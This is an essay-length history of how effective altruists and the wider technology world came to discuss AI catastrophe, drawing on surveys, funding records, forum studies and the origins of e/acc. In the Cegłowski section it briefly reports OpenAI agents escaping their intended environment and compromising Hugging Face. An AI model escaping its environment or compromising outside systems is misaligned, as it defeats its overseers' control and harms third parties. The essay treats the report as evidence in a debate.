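The movement has surveyed itself in most years since 2014. Since 2015 the organisers have asked respondents roughly "how much you think each of these causes should be prioritized by EAs", on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority. Respondents may give several causes the top rating.

| Survey | How respondents rated the causes |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Global poverty well ahead |
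| 2017 | 601 people rated global poverty the top priority and 237 rated AI the top priority |
| 2018 | Global poverty the largest single cause; 2,455 people rated at least one cause |
| 2019 | Global poverty first, climate change second, AI risk a close third, counting top ratings from 1,687 people |
| 2020 | Global poverty highest on average; AI risk and research into comparing causes level behind it |
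| 2022 | Global poverty and AI risk about level, biosecurity close behind; about 3,000 people |
| 2024 | AI risk and global poverty level; 35 per cent rated AI the top priority and 30 per cent poverty; about 1,850 people |

Hurford and Barnett, in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, found that respondents were already moving away from poverty and becoming more favourable to AI between 2015 and 2017. Most of the rise also came before ChatGPT, since the 2022 survey ran in November and December of that year, when the chatbot had barely appeared. So ChatGPT, which shifted opinion elsewhere, was mostly not what moved effective altruists towards AI.

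The survey's respondents are self-selected and differ each time, so a rising average may mean that members changed their minds, that new members brought different views, or that unhappy members left. The organisers also changed the list of causes, and listing many dangers separately splits the longtermist vote. When Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs the survey, combined AI with biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks in 2018, global poverty's lead shrank considerably but did not vanish.

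Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* added a question that made respondents pick one of five broad causes, and the long-term future came first with 41 per cent. Not all of those people were worried about AI. Among respondents who had rated climate change the top priority, 46 per cent chose the long-term future on this question.

The most striking gap is between more and less committed members. Respondents rate their own engagement, and those who choose one of the top two levels make up roughly 55 per cent of the sample. Elsey and Moss, in their *EA Survey* report on 2022, looked at which kinds of cause each person rated highest:

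| 2022 | Only a longtermist cause | Only a neartermist cause |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged | 47% | 13% |
| Less engaged | 26% | 31% |

"Neartermist" here means global poverty, mental health and similar causes. The rest of each group gave their highest rating to both kinds of cause or to neither, as someone would who put animal welfare first. The list contained five longtermist causes and only three neartermist ones, so respondents had more chances to rate a longtermist cause highest. That may inflate the longtermist share overall, but it can't easily explain the gap, since both groups saw the same list. (What the gap says about persuasion and selection is a harder matter, since people who disliked the emphasis on AI may simply have drifted off.)

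People looked less partisan when they were asked to divide resources among causes instead of rating them. About 600 people answered a supplementary survey between December 2023 and January 2024, and on average they allocated 29.7 per cent to global health and development, 23.2 per cent to AI risk, 18.7 per cent to farm animals and 16 per cent to other existential risks. In 2024, even highly engaged respondents allocated 29.6 per cent to near-term help for people, compared with 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes. Less engaged respondents allocated 45.8 per cent to near-term help and 29.7 per cent to longtermist causes.

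Effective altruists who put AI first also often held several unusual philosophical views together. Elsey and Moss found that people who rated AI highly as a cause tended to agree that the very long-term future matters most, to accept long odds and risk neutrality, and to think that most future value lies in digital minds. Support for biosecurity and nuclear security had much weaker links to these views.

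Agreement with longtermism depends on how the statement is worded. In 2020, 68.5 per cent of respondents endorsed a statement of longtermism. In 2022, 46 per cent agreed that anyone trying to do good should care above all about how their actions affect the distant future, and 37 per cent disagreed. The 2022 statement was new and demanding, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that support had fallen. Opinion was also polarised, with answers clustered on either side of the middle.

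The best evidence that individuals changed their minds comes from a 2019 survey. Of 1,944 people who answered, 42 per cent said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined. Among the switchers who named their old cause, 57 per cent had started with global poverty. When asked to pick one broad cause, a little over half of all switchers chose the long-term future. Of the people who put poverty first, 84 per cent had never switched, while 55 per cent of those who chose the long-term future had previously favoured something else. The survey relied on people's memories and missed those who had left, but it shows that the movement's priorities did not change only because new people replaced old ones.

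### Who paid for the change

GiveWell's funding began to shift before most effective altruists' priorities did. In 2011, with support from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, it began a project called GiveWell Labs to look for unproven interventions that would do exceptional good if they worked. The project became Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2014 and separated from GiveWell in 2017. Karnofsky, who led it, called the approach "hits-based giving", by analogy with investors who expect most of their bets to fail. AI safety fitted this approach far better than GiveWell's demand for proven results, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy made it a priority.

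80,000 Hours has put AI at or near the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems since 2016. It originally told students that they might do more good as bankers who gave away their salaries than as charity workers. It later dropped that advice and steered people towards AI research, AI policy, biosecurity and building the movement. In 2025 it made AGI its main focus.

The Centre for Effective Altruism funded hundreds of local groups, many of them at universities, and wrote reading lists for them. Gleiberman reports that Open Philanthropy offered lecturers roughly $30,000 to $50,000 to create courses on effective altruism and longtermism, and that in 2022 it gave a student AI safety group at Harvard $250,000 to rent and furnish an office for a year. Members who favoured bednets mostly helped by donating from the jobs they already had, while those who accepted the argument about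 AI could find jobs, office space and colleagues inside the movement.

Some organisers worried about what students took away from these groups. According to *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, people in reading groups may skim the texts and accept the conclusions without understanding the arguments, or notice that they are confused and accept the conclusions anyway.

Effective altruism briefly had abundant funding in 2022. Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation opened the Future Fund that February and planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year. Nick Beckstead, who had co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and written a dissertation on the importance of the far future, ran the fund, and MacAskill advised it. The foundation also paid for effective altruists to spend several months in the Bahamas, where FTX was based, working remotely on their projects.

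*What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) quotes a pseudonymous writer, Sven Rone, who warned in September 2022 that relying on ultra-wealthy donors created conflicts of interest, and that an attack on FTX's image could also damage effective altruism's reputation. Two months later, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the company could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

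The movement lost money and much of its reputation when FTX collapsed, but AI risk remained a priority. In the 2022 survey, which members answered while the scandal was in the news, they rated AI risk about as highly as global poverty. Its average rating had risen again by 2024. Open Philanthropy, a much older source of funds, was still paying for the work, and ChatGPT had made the subject harder to dismiss.

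### Four ways of keeping a view alive

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, studied what holds the AI safety community together. Their paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the community behind these choices is also shaping how companies, academics, journalists and governments think about AI. The researchers traced this influence through four kinds of activity, starting with the forums and career advice.

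On the forums, newcomers meet both the argument and the people making it, and career advisers then help them turn their interest into a plan. The 2019 survey is consistent with this. Respondents coached by 80,000 Hours were about 15 percentage points more likely than similar respondents to choose the long-term future as their one cause, and LessWrong members were about 20 points more likely. However, people who ask 80,000 Hours for coaching may already share its priorities, and the full statistical model explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in people's choices.

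Forecasting turns a speculative event into a number that people can debate, track and use in funding decisions. In principle, that number can fall as easily as rise. Research papers describe the concern in technical terms, and effective altruists share and discuss them on the same forums where they argue about philosophy and careers. A student can therefore find current research, job openings and reasons to worry about AI in one place.

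In September 2022, the Future Fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved its 15 per cent estimate of the chance that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe through losing control of AGI, if AGI was developed by 2070, down to 7 per cent or up to 35 per cent. It made a similar offer for its 20 per cent estimate of the chance of AGI by 2043, with thresholds of 10 and 45 per cent. The fund asked entrants to post their work, or a link to it, on the EA Forum, LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum (a sister site of LessWrong for technical research), but it also let them publish elsewhere. The prize was a generous invitation to dissent, but critics had to shift the fund's own probabilities to win the $500,000.

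*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study's account of close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on reputation. It sees a risk of intellectual monoculture and proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check them. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes the study's description of practitioners as people who want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events", and treats it as one example of a wider habit of defining AI safety by future catastrophe. This is a frame in Entman's sense, because the definition of the field already selects the problem.

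Conferences, prizes, jargon and shared venues are common in academic fields such as economics and climate science, so their presence in AI safety doesn't count against that field's conclusions. It is less usual that a few allied funders paid for the forums, careers advice, research and prizes, which left sceptics with few paid positions from which to object. The claim that the overlapping groups form a single community also fits people who work on AI safety better than effective altruists at large, who in 2023 still wanted global health to receive the largest share of the money.

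### Was the agenda there from the start?

MacAskill has described the shift as slow persuasion. In 2022, while promoting his book *What We Owe the Future*, he wrote that the idea of helping unknown future people did not move him at first. Gleiberman thinks this history is misleading, and argues that the founders cared about AI and existential risk from the beginning, presented poverty relief to the public because it was easier to like, and then steered suitable recruits towards the other two causes.

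Gleiberman followed the movement's online discussions for four years without taking part and analysed 4,836 of more than 12,000 collected documents, including 849 from the EA Forum and 242 from LessWrong. Ord had known Bostrom since 2003 and worked at his Future of Humanity Institute when he came up with Giving What We Can. By 2010 MacAskill was speaking approvingly on forums of existential risk as a cause, and in 2012 he wrote that new members tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and often came to accept the arguments about existential risk. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, advised that the future 80,000 Hours should "talk about lives saved with their public face" and let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that existential risk could not be the movement's public face, and Alexander agreed that people who supported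 the cause should be fairly quiet about it in public.

The Centre for Effective Altruism used the marketing term "funnel" for its outreach, in which a large general audience narrows to a small core who devote their careers to the movement. Gleiberman argues that vague phrases such as "doing good" and "the world's most pressing problems" made it easier for people to move towards the core, because the words stayed the same while their meaning changed. Newcomers understood impartiality as caring about poor people far away, while the core understood it as caring about people who do not exist yet.

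Some members felt deceived. One wrote in 2017 of being disturbed to hear colleagues say that global poverty was just a way to draw people in. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016 and agreed with the focus on the far future, was still uneasy that the structure resembled "a conspiracy or a church", with easily digestible ideas on the outside and very different ones inside. Others disagree that they were misled. A member called Jeremy, who came for GiveWell's charities and took several years to accept longtermism, "never felt duped or bait-and-switched", because openness to changing causes had always been part of the appeal.

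The two accounts are largely compatible. People can honestly weigh an argument even if someone else designed the setting to raise it, and Gleiberman does not doubt that longtermists are sincere. The documents are strong evidence that many leaders took AI risk seriously early on and that some deliberately kept it in the background. They are weaker evidence that poverty relief was only ever a way to draw people in, because Gleiberman prioritized posts by leaders and posts about outreach, where discussion of strategy is to be expected.

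Karnofsky's history also fits poorly with the stronger claim. In May 2012 he published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute on LessWrong, explaining why he didn't recommend donating to it. In 2016 he said publicly that he had changed his mind about the risks of AI, and Open Philanthropy began funding the institute soon afterwards. Karnofsky did the most to direct the movement's largest fortune towards AI safety, and he seems to have been persuaded publicly, over several years.

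The early surveys don't show ordinary members moving steadily down a funnel from global poverty towards AI risk. In 2015, veteran members favoured global poverty more than newcomers did, but by 2017 the pattern had reversed. If the funnel worked as Gleiberman describes, its effect on members became visible only around the time Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours openly put AI first.

The movement's organisers eventually accepted part of the complaint. A 2019 guide for local groups still suggested that it was easier to start conversations with poverty and animal welfare, but warned that people who had heard only about those causes might feel misled if they came to an event about speculative research.

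## How did the wider technology world talk about AI catastrophe?

Most programmers, founders and investors belonged to neither LessWrong nor effective altruism. They heard from celebrities, mostly within a few months in 2014 and 2015, that AI might destroy humanity, and they argued about it on sites where people weren't expected to have read Bostrom.

### The warnings and the first replies

In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that people building AI were "summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns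 on the dangers of technology. The same month, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told Reddit users that he expected machines to be useful for a few decades and then intelligent enough to be a concern, and that he did not understand why some people weren't worried.

None of the three was an AI researcher, and headlines were too short to explain the argument. Newspapers often printed the warnings beside a picture of the robot from the *Terminator* films, which suggests a machine that hates people, unlike Bostrom's paperclip machine. So some of the technologists who laughed at the warnings were probably laughing at an idea the rationalists didn't hold.

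Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, made the argument in more detail on his blog, which start-up founders followed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (February 2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more likely to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He attributed the danger to instrumental convergence rather than malice, and he recommended Bostrom's book.

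In the second part, published in March, Altman called on governments to regulate the technology by monitoring progress, requiring that development beyond a certain point take place on computers cut off from any network, and funding groups that followed the rules. Critics of his later calls for regulation, many of them open-source developers, accused him of wanting rules that would shut out competitors. That motive is harder to find in the 2015 posts, which he wrote months before he co-founded OpenAI.

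Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in March 2015. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded in a few hundred years, he argued, but nobody could do anything useful about it now.

In comparing the danger to overcrowding on Mars, Ng accepted that it was possible but assumed that it was very far away and that early work would be wasted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Companies were spending heavily to reach AGI, whereas nobody was paying to overcrowd Mars. The rest of the disagreement is about when the danger might arrive, and Ng thought it was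 further off than most of his colleagues did when asked.

Others objected to the warnings themselves. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to people who raised alarm about an AI apocalypse. Its concern that fear would hold back useful technology was an early version of the lost-progress frame.

### Cegłowski's case against superintelligence

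Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who ran the bookmarking site Pinboard, wrote the fullest reply from inside the industry. He gave *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* as a talk to web developers in Zagreb in October 2016, when public opinion was beginning to turn against large technology companies. He started with the physicists who wondered, before the first atomic test, whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Then he laid out Bostrom's case as a chain of premises:

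- Thinking machines are possible, because brains exist.
- Brains work by ordinary physics.
- Many kinds of mind are possible, including minds very unlike ours.
- Some possible minds are much more intelligent than any human.
- A machine could think at the speed of a computer.
- A machine could redesign itself to become more intelligent.

He allowed that anyone who accepts all of these premises should expect trouble, but he offered two ways to reject the argument. One is to examine it from the inside and show that a premise is false. The other is to look from the outside at the people making it. If people in robes invite you to join their compound, you may not be able to refute their theology on the spot, but the robes and the compound are reasons to stay away.

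His inside arguments vary in strength. In several, he distinguishes intelligence from power. Hawking could not have forced an unwilling cat into its carrier, and the Australian army lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s despite having machine guns. These examples are evidence against the idea that a more intelligent being would win immediately and easily. They are weaker evidence that it would eventually lose, since people do get cats to the vet and have wiped out many species without trying very hard.

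Cegłowski also doubted that a brilliant machine would pursue one simple goal, because the complex minds we know have tangled motives. He thought a paperclip machine might well spend its time writing poems about paperclips, and he recalled a very intelligent roommate who mostly lay about. This is a fair criticism of the paperclip story and of any argument that treats a mind as a formula plus a goal. But a machine with complicated motives could still be dangerous, just as humans, whose motives are complicated, have sometimes harmed other animals such as emus.

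In 2016, AI's successes came from feeding enormous amounts of data to fairly simple networks, and Cegłowski saw nothing in them that could make itself far more intelligent by rewriting itself. He noted that a brain surgeon can't get better at surgery by operating on his own brain. He was right about the method, since the language models that followed also came from large amounts of data and computing power. He did not foresee that these models would become useful for AI research. A system that can do its makers' research can improve its successor without rewriting itself. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which reports that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

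Another of his points supports the other side. He said that people cannot build a secure webcam, so they will not program perfect ethics into a superintelligence on the first try. This is a strong objection to the plan of making AI safe that way, but it does not show that the danger is unreal. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason for despair in 2022.

Cegłowski thought that, seen from the outside, the belief flattered the people who held it. In his view, it made programmers the most important people in history, promised eternal life, and resembled a religion for people who think they have outgrown religion. He argued that it encouraged believers to collect power and data while they waited for the machine, and that it drew attention away from surveillance and the ways people already used algorithms against one another.

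A person without time to check an argument can reasonably use such signs to decide whom to trust. But the signs don't show whether the argument is sound, and some of the people who made it, such as Turing, had no compound and no followers. Cegłowski's own opening example also counts against this method. The fear of burning the atmosphere sounded as grandiose as any fear about AI, and the physicists settled it by calculating.

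He had a better point when he called AI risk "string theory for programmers", meaning that it was fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment. That was largely true in 2016 and is less so now. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, after which OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models. The incident shows that AI systems can get past the limits their makers set, but whether one could defeat humanity is still a matter of argument.

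Cegłowski's remark about power has held up best. People who expected superintelligence did found laboratories that raced one another to build it, and those who fear concentrated power have criticized this ever since.

### What people wrote on Reddit and Hacker News

Well-known writers are a poor guide to what ordinary users thought. In *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected 33,912 comments that mentioned AI from 388 subreddits, Reddit's separate forums. The comments date from 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released, to 8 June 2023. The researchers then used software to group comments with similar language into 232 topics.

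The ten largest topics covered 29 per cent of the comments:

| Topic (the researchers' label) | Comments |
|---|---|
| Consciousness and intelligence of AI | 1,488 |
| AI in gaming and strategy | 1,424 |
| AI models and prompt engineering | 1,150 |
| OpenAI and the AI industry | 1,112 |
| GPT models and applications | 965 |
| Potential impact of AI on society | 893 |
| Large language model training | 771 |
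| Art and creativity of AI | 745 |
| AGI and GPT models | 701 |
| AI and job automation | 581 |

Extinction is not among the largest topics, although these months included the release of GPT-4 and the first of the public letters about AI risk. People may have raised it while discussing AGI or the impact on society, and some of the 222 smaller topics may be about it. Still, if Reddit users had been mostly concerned with a machine takeover, it would probably have ranked near the top.

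The topic labels may be misleading. The gaming topic, whose leading keywords include "play", "game" and "win", dominated r/wallstreetbets, a forum for people who gamble on shares. A "play" there is usually a trade, so the topic may include a good deal of talk about buying AI shares.

Qi and colleagues then compared technology forums with others, using the ten subreddits that had the most comments, and concluded that the technology forums were more polarised about AI. They classed seven of the ten as technology forums and the other three, r/Futurology, r/wallstreetbets and r/slatestarcodex, as non-technical. r/slatestarcodex is a rationalist community for readers of Scott Alexander's blog, yet it supplied a fifth of the comments that represented the non-technical public. r/singularity, whose members look forward to superhuman AI, supplied 44 per cent of the technology comments.

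The result is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers used a standard dictionary program to count emotional words and found slightly more positive and negative ones in comments from the technology forums. If the figures are percentages of all words, as the program normally reports, the differences are about one extra negative word and half an extra positive word per thousand. A higher average doesn't show that a group is polarised, since its members could all be equally excited and anxious.

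*Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit* (Yang, Han and Diesner, 2025) covers 26 AI subreddits from 2005 to early 2023 and sorts topics by how attention to them changed over time. Self-driving cars were a vanishing topic, the Metaverse was short-lived, and the replacement of workers was emerging. "Civilization and AI" was resurgent, meaning that attention to it faded and then returned. Most of the emerging and resurgent topics were associated with wider, deeper or more controversial discussions, while the vanishing and short-lived ones were not. This fits the idea that large questions about AI's effect on civilisation return with each advance. But the data stop a few months after ChatGPT's release, and people who join AI forums are more interested in such questions than other Reddit users.

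The longest record for Hacker News comes from an April Fools' project, *Sixteen year trends in AI doom on HN*, by a programmer using the name easygenes (2026). The project used an AI model to score the top posts and their top comments back to 2010. The model made more than 300,000 judgements of how much "disgruntled AI pessimism" each item contained. By this measure, pessimism had roughly doubled every year since ChatGPT's release, a rise of about tenfold, and reached a record in the spring of 2026.

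There are reasons to be careful with this number. The maker built the tool to test a feeling that the site had become too negative, and had no human readers check the model's scores. The model may also misjudge the tone of comments from 2010, when people talked about AI differently. If the score adds up all the pessimism on the site, it will rise whenever AI takes up more of the front page, even if nobody's opinion changes. The scores also cover every complaint about AI, including dull writing, bad code and lost jobs, so the "doom" in the project's title mostly doesn't refer to extinction.

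An analysis of 6,374 Reddit posts from 29 January to 1 March 2026 grouped them into 23 clusters, the largest of which held only about a tenth of the posts. The angriest or gloomiest clusters were about job losses, floods of AI-generated content, loss of trust in particular AI companies, cheating in schools and the displacement of artists. Existential risk was not among the most negative subjects. The 40 search terms used to collect the posts included "AI safety" and "AI alignment" but also "AI replace jobs", so the mix of subjects partly reflects the choice of terms, and the differences in tone between clusters are more informative.

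### Why tone is a poor guide to belief

Most of these studies measure sentiment, which is an unreliable guide to whether people fear catastrophe. Someone who calmly writes that the chance of human extinction is 20 per cent, and gives reasons, will probably get a neutral score. Someone furious about a useless customer-service chatbot will get a very negative one, as will a sceptic who mocks people for believing in killer robots.

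In Qi and colleagues' data, members of r/singularity, a forum for people who take superhuman machines seriously, wrote mostly positive comments about AI. On r/slatestarcodex, where many readers also expect such machines, negative comments outnumbered positive ones. The sentiment scores distinguish the two groups but don't reflect how much they agreed about what was coming.

The scoring is also rough. Qi and colleagues had ChatGPT label each comment positive, neutral or negative, then compared its labels with their own on 200 comments. ChatGPT scored 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the two human readers often disagreed before settling on a label.

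Finally, these studies count comments, not people. On r/aiwars, where users argue about AI art, 249 people wrote 1,227 of the sampled comments, about five each. On r/technology, the average was 1.3 per person. Most readers write nothing, and a small number of people who argue every day can set a forum's tone.

Sorting posts by kind of risk, as the LessWrong researchers did, comes closer to measuring belief. Doing the same for Hacker News and Reddit would also provide the comparison their study lacked.

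### What AI researchers said when asked

Most surveys of technologists about AI polled AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013. They ran it because some people worried about superintelligence while others ignored it or called it science fiction, and nobody knew how common either attitude was. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive around 2040 to 2050.

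AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, later ran the best-known series of surveys. Its researchers write to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences and ask about dates, risks and research priorities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported on the largest wave, from October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version under the same title in October 2025, with fuller results from 2022.

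| Wave | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |

The question about an extremely bad outcome asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other questions asked directly for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version asked about AI advances in general, another about people's inability to control AI, and a third, new in 2023, about the next 100 years. The 10 per cent median came from the version about control.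 Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the probability should have been no higher than in the general version, but naming a mechanism apparently made the danger easier to imagine.

Respondents' estimates varied widely. For the general version of the question in 2023, the mean was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

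Optimism and fear often went together, so a sentiment score would misclassify many people. In 2023, 68 per cent of survey respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. More than half of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

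Researchers' opinions about timing changed much more than their opinions about risk. High-level machine intelligence means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 researchers as a group gave it an even chance of arriving by 2061. In 2022 they gave 2060, and a year later, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, they gave 2047. Even the 2016 forecast was far sooner than Ng's few hundred years. The median estimate of the chance of disaster did not change, and the average for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 per cent.

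Small changes in a question could shift researchers' forecasts more than a year of progress in AI. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend. Grace and colleagues suspect a framing effect, though other differences between the two sets of questions may contribute. Researchers who named a date for a given probability also expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while those who gave a probability for a given date expected it in 34.

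Some forecasts by people who build AI already look too slow. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within about 19 years. Less than three years later, the companies described in *Pacing the Frontier* believed they could be close to fully automating AI research.

### Did worried researchers skew the result?

The 5 per cent figure from the AI Impacts survey made headlines in January 2024, and several researchers objected. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects their complaints. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders close to effective altruism. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the existential-risk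 perspective for granted. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had not recruited from the main AI ethics conferences.

The most serious objection to the survey is that people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer it. Katja Grace, who has led every wave, responds to this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025. The invitation mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only 10 per cent reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought,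 the median estimate was also 5 per cent.

This last check is persuasive, since people who have hardly thought about AI risk are unlikely to have answered a survey because of it. But it also makes the figure less impressive, because many of the experts were giving a first impression. A careful person may answer with a round 5 per cent because they can't rule catastrophe out.

In a study of forecasting that Grace discusses, people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike. Grace replies that someone who meant a tiny number would have typed 0 or 1, and that confusion about small probabilities can't explain the many researchers who answered 10 per cent or more. Both are good points, but they support the high answers better than the exact median.

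In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard answered a version of the same question before it began, and their median answer fell between 40 and 60 per cent. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys. Even so, the researchers' 5 per cent does not look like the answer of a self-selected group of worried people. The bias could also run the other way, since expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field's potential, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

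Dietterich's complaint about assumptions applies to the question that told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist. It applies less to the three direct questions about extinction, which did not include that assumption and produced similar medians. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because respondents may have had quite different disasters in mind, and Grace concedes that few of them may have meant literal extinction.

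### A different question, a different answer

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words instead of giving probabilities, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Only 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and job losses (7.1). About 5 per cent were most worried by hype about AI.

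Among the categories, alignment and control had 4.0 per cent and the concentration of power had 3.9 per cent. These two fears divided rationalists from open-source developers, but neither was close to being the leading worry among researchers.

The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for a probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Grace replies that their survey had a response rate of only 4 per cent, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6 per cent. The team sent 99,516 invitations, 7,595 people started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and the analysis used 4,260 responses. The lower rate counts only the responses analysed, while the higher one counts everyone who started. About 5 per cent of those invited finished, compared with 14 per cent for the AI Impacts survey of 2023, which paid people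 $50 to take part.

These findings are compatible, because a researcher can believe that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending human control of the future and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. In 2023, when AI Impacts respondents rated eleven possible problems over the next thirty years, 86 per cent thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 per cent said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Over half also thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

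Seventy per cent of the 2023 respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but they disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When asked what pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 per cent chose slower, 38 per cent chose faster, and 27 per cent chose the current speed. AI Impacts ran another wave of the survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace said the results would be published soon.

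Opinion seems to have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The size of the change is uncertain because the 2023 question had offered no option to stop. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked more modestly for American support for an international effort to build the means to slow down if necessary. According to Axios, the Trump administration saw a slowdown as itself dangerous because China would not pause.

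## Why did an accelerationist movement appear, and what does it say about extinction?

In 2023, many of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey favoured faster progress, and a few people on Twitter had already built an ideology on that preference. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), holds that people should speed up technology, especially AI, and leave the consequences to markets. Its supporters mostly think that AI won't wipe humanity out. Some of its founders also want intelligence to move from biological bodies into machines.

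### A joke about effective altruism

Accelerationism is older than e/acc. The British philosopher Nick Land, a leading member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit in the 1990s, described capitalism as a force that remakes society outside human control. He expected the human species to disintegrate once AI became good enough. Some left-wing accelerationists wanted to intensify capitalism for a different reason, hoping its contradictions would break it.

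The founders of e/acc were mostly technology workers who met on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many worked for large companies and found them stifling, according to Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (2024), an essay in The New Atlantis. They talked late at night in Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. They bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety researchers, and a friend coined the name as a parody of "effective altruism", according to *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), an informal transcript of a March 2023 Twitter Spaces conversation between the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and two of the founders, known as Beff Jezos and Bayeslord. In May 2022 four pseudonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle, introduced the idea in a newsletter.

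That was six months before ChatGPT, so the founders can't have been reacting to public alarm about chatbots. Bayeslord traced the impulse partly to Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the possibility that some future invention will devastate civilisation by default. Bostrom reasoned that preventing this would take much stronger policing and global government. Bayeslord, who admitted to paraphrasing heavily, remembered the paper as recommending a worldwide panopticon, but Bostrom was describing what would be necessary if such an invention appeared. The paper seemed more threatening to Bayeslord after the pandemic, and as Bankman-Fried gained political influence. Effective altruism was then at its richest, and e/acc began partly as a revolt against it.

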